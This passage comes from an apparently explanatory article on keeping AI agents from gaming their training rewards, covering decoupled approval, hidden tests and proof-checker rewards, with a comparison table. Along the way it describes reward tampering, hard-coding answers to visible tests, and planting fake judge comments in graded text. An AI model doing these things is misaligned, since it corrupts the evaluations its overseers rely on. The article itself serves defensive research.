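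working: ½ × 1 + ½ × 10 = 5.5

tampering: ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5

Working comes out ahead, so training makes tampering less likely. Tampering still corrupts the ratings, but it raises the rating of both actions by chance and gets no special credit. If the agent tampers with probability q, the lead for working is 1 − q. This lead shrinks to zero as q approaches 1, so the method works best when tampering is still rare.

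The arithmetic depends on tampering raising all ratings alike. If it raised only the rating for tampering and left working with a rating of 0, the averages would be 0.5 for working and 5 for tampering, and the agent would learn to tamper. Decoupling doesn't protect against manipulation in the text being graded, because a fake comment from the judge works just as well in an answer that nobody acts on. The supervisor also has to rate an action that didn't happen, which is easy for a proposed move but means the supervisor can't run the result to see whether it works.

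Uesato and colleagues compared it with alternatives, including a penalty from a neural network trained to detect tampering. The network needs labelled examples of tampering, so it may miss kinds nobody has thought of.

#### Tests the actor can't reach

When the actor writes programs, it is usually simpler to store the tests where the actor can't read or change them. The training software can then run them on a clean copy of the finished program. This arrangement is meant to make tampering impossible, whereas decoupled approval lets the actor tamper but doesn't reward it for tampering.

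An actor that can read the tests can cheat even if it can't change them. Lambert's Fibonacci tests use the inputs 0, 1 and 10, so the actor could write a program that returns 0, 1 and 55 for those inputs and nonsense for everything else. Hidden tests on other inputs would catch this.

Hidden tests can still leak slowly if their results determine the reward. Over thousands of updates, the actor learns what tends to pass, including any mistakes in the tests, even though it never sees them. A developer therefore needs a separate set of tests or answers that is not used in training, such as the answers Zhou used to measure the judge–truth gap.

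A proof checker is harder to influence, but it can't always reach a verdict. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the most common answer among the actor's attempts earns the normal reward only if a proof checker confirms it. The best version, which used a specially designed reward for cases where the proof failed, scored within 0.1 points of training on known answers. Giving no reward in those cases lowered the score by only 1.3 points. Rewarding the majority answer lowered it by 6.1, which was worse than ordinary majority voting with no proof checker. An outside check loses much of its value if the system relies on the model's own answer whenever the check is inconclusive.

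### The options side by side

These are the main ways to separate the roles, including several from earlier sections. Most pipelines could combine them:

| Separation | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | Updates for one role spoiling the other | Blind spots of the base model | A second set of weights to train; no transfer of skill between roles |
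| Frozen copy as grader | A grader that becomes more lenient during training | Fixed biases, such as a liking for length | Patches for each known bias; possibly a limit on progress |
| Grader that learns from fresh evidence | Fixed biases and limits | Errors in the evidence, such as pairs in the wrong order | More training, and outside checks on the evidence |
| Grader from another model family | Self-preference and errors specific to one family | Errors that most models share | Access to a second capable model |
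| New conversation | Leniency towards work earlier in the same conversation | Self-preference and shared blind spots | Rereading the work |
| Grader that answers first, or sees a source document | Being persuaded by a plausible wrong answer | The grader's own errors | Extra computing; answers that can be matched, or a reliable source |
| Opposed rewards, or rewards for evidence | Collusion | Attempts to fool whoever decides | Harder training; a way to verify the evidence |
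| Decoupled approval | Credit for tampering with feedback | Selective tampering, and manipulation inside the graded text | Feedback on actions that never happen |
| Hidden tests with no write access | Edited tests and memorised answers | Wrong or incomplete tests | Writing, storing and replacing the tests |
| Outside check on answers | Persuasion and errors that judges share | Pointless tasks, and anything the check doesn't cover | Available for only some kinds of task |
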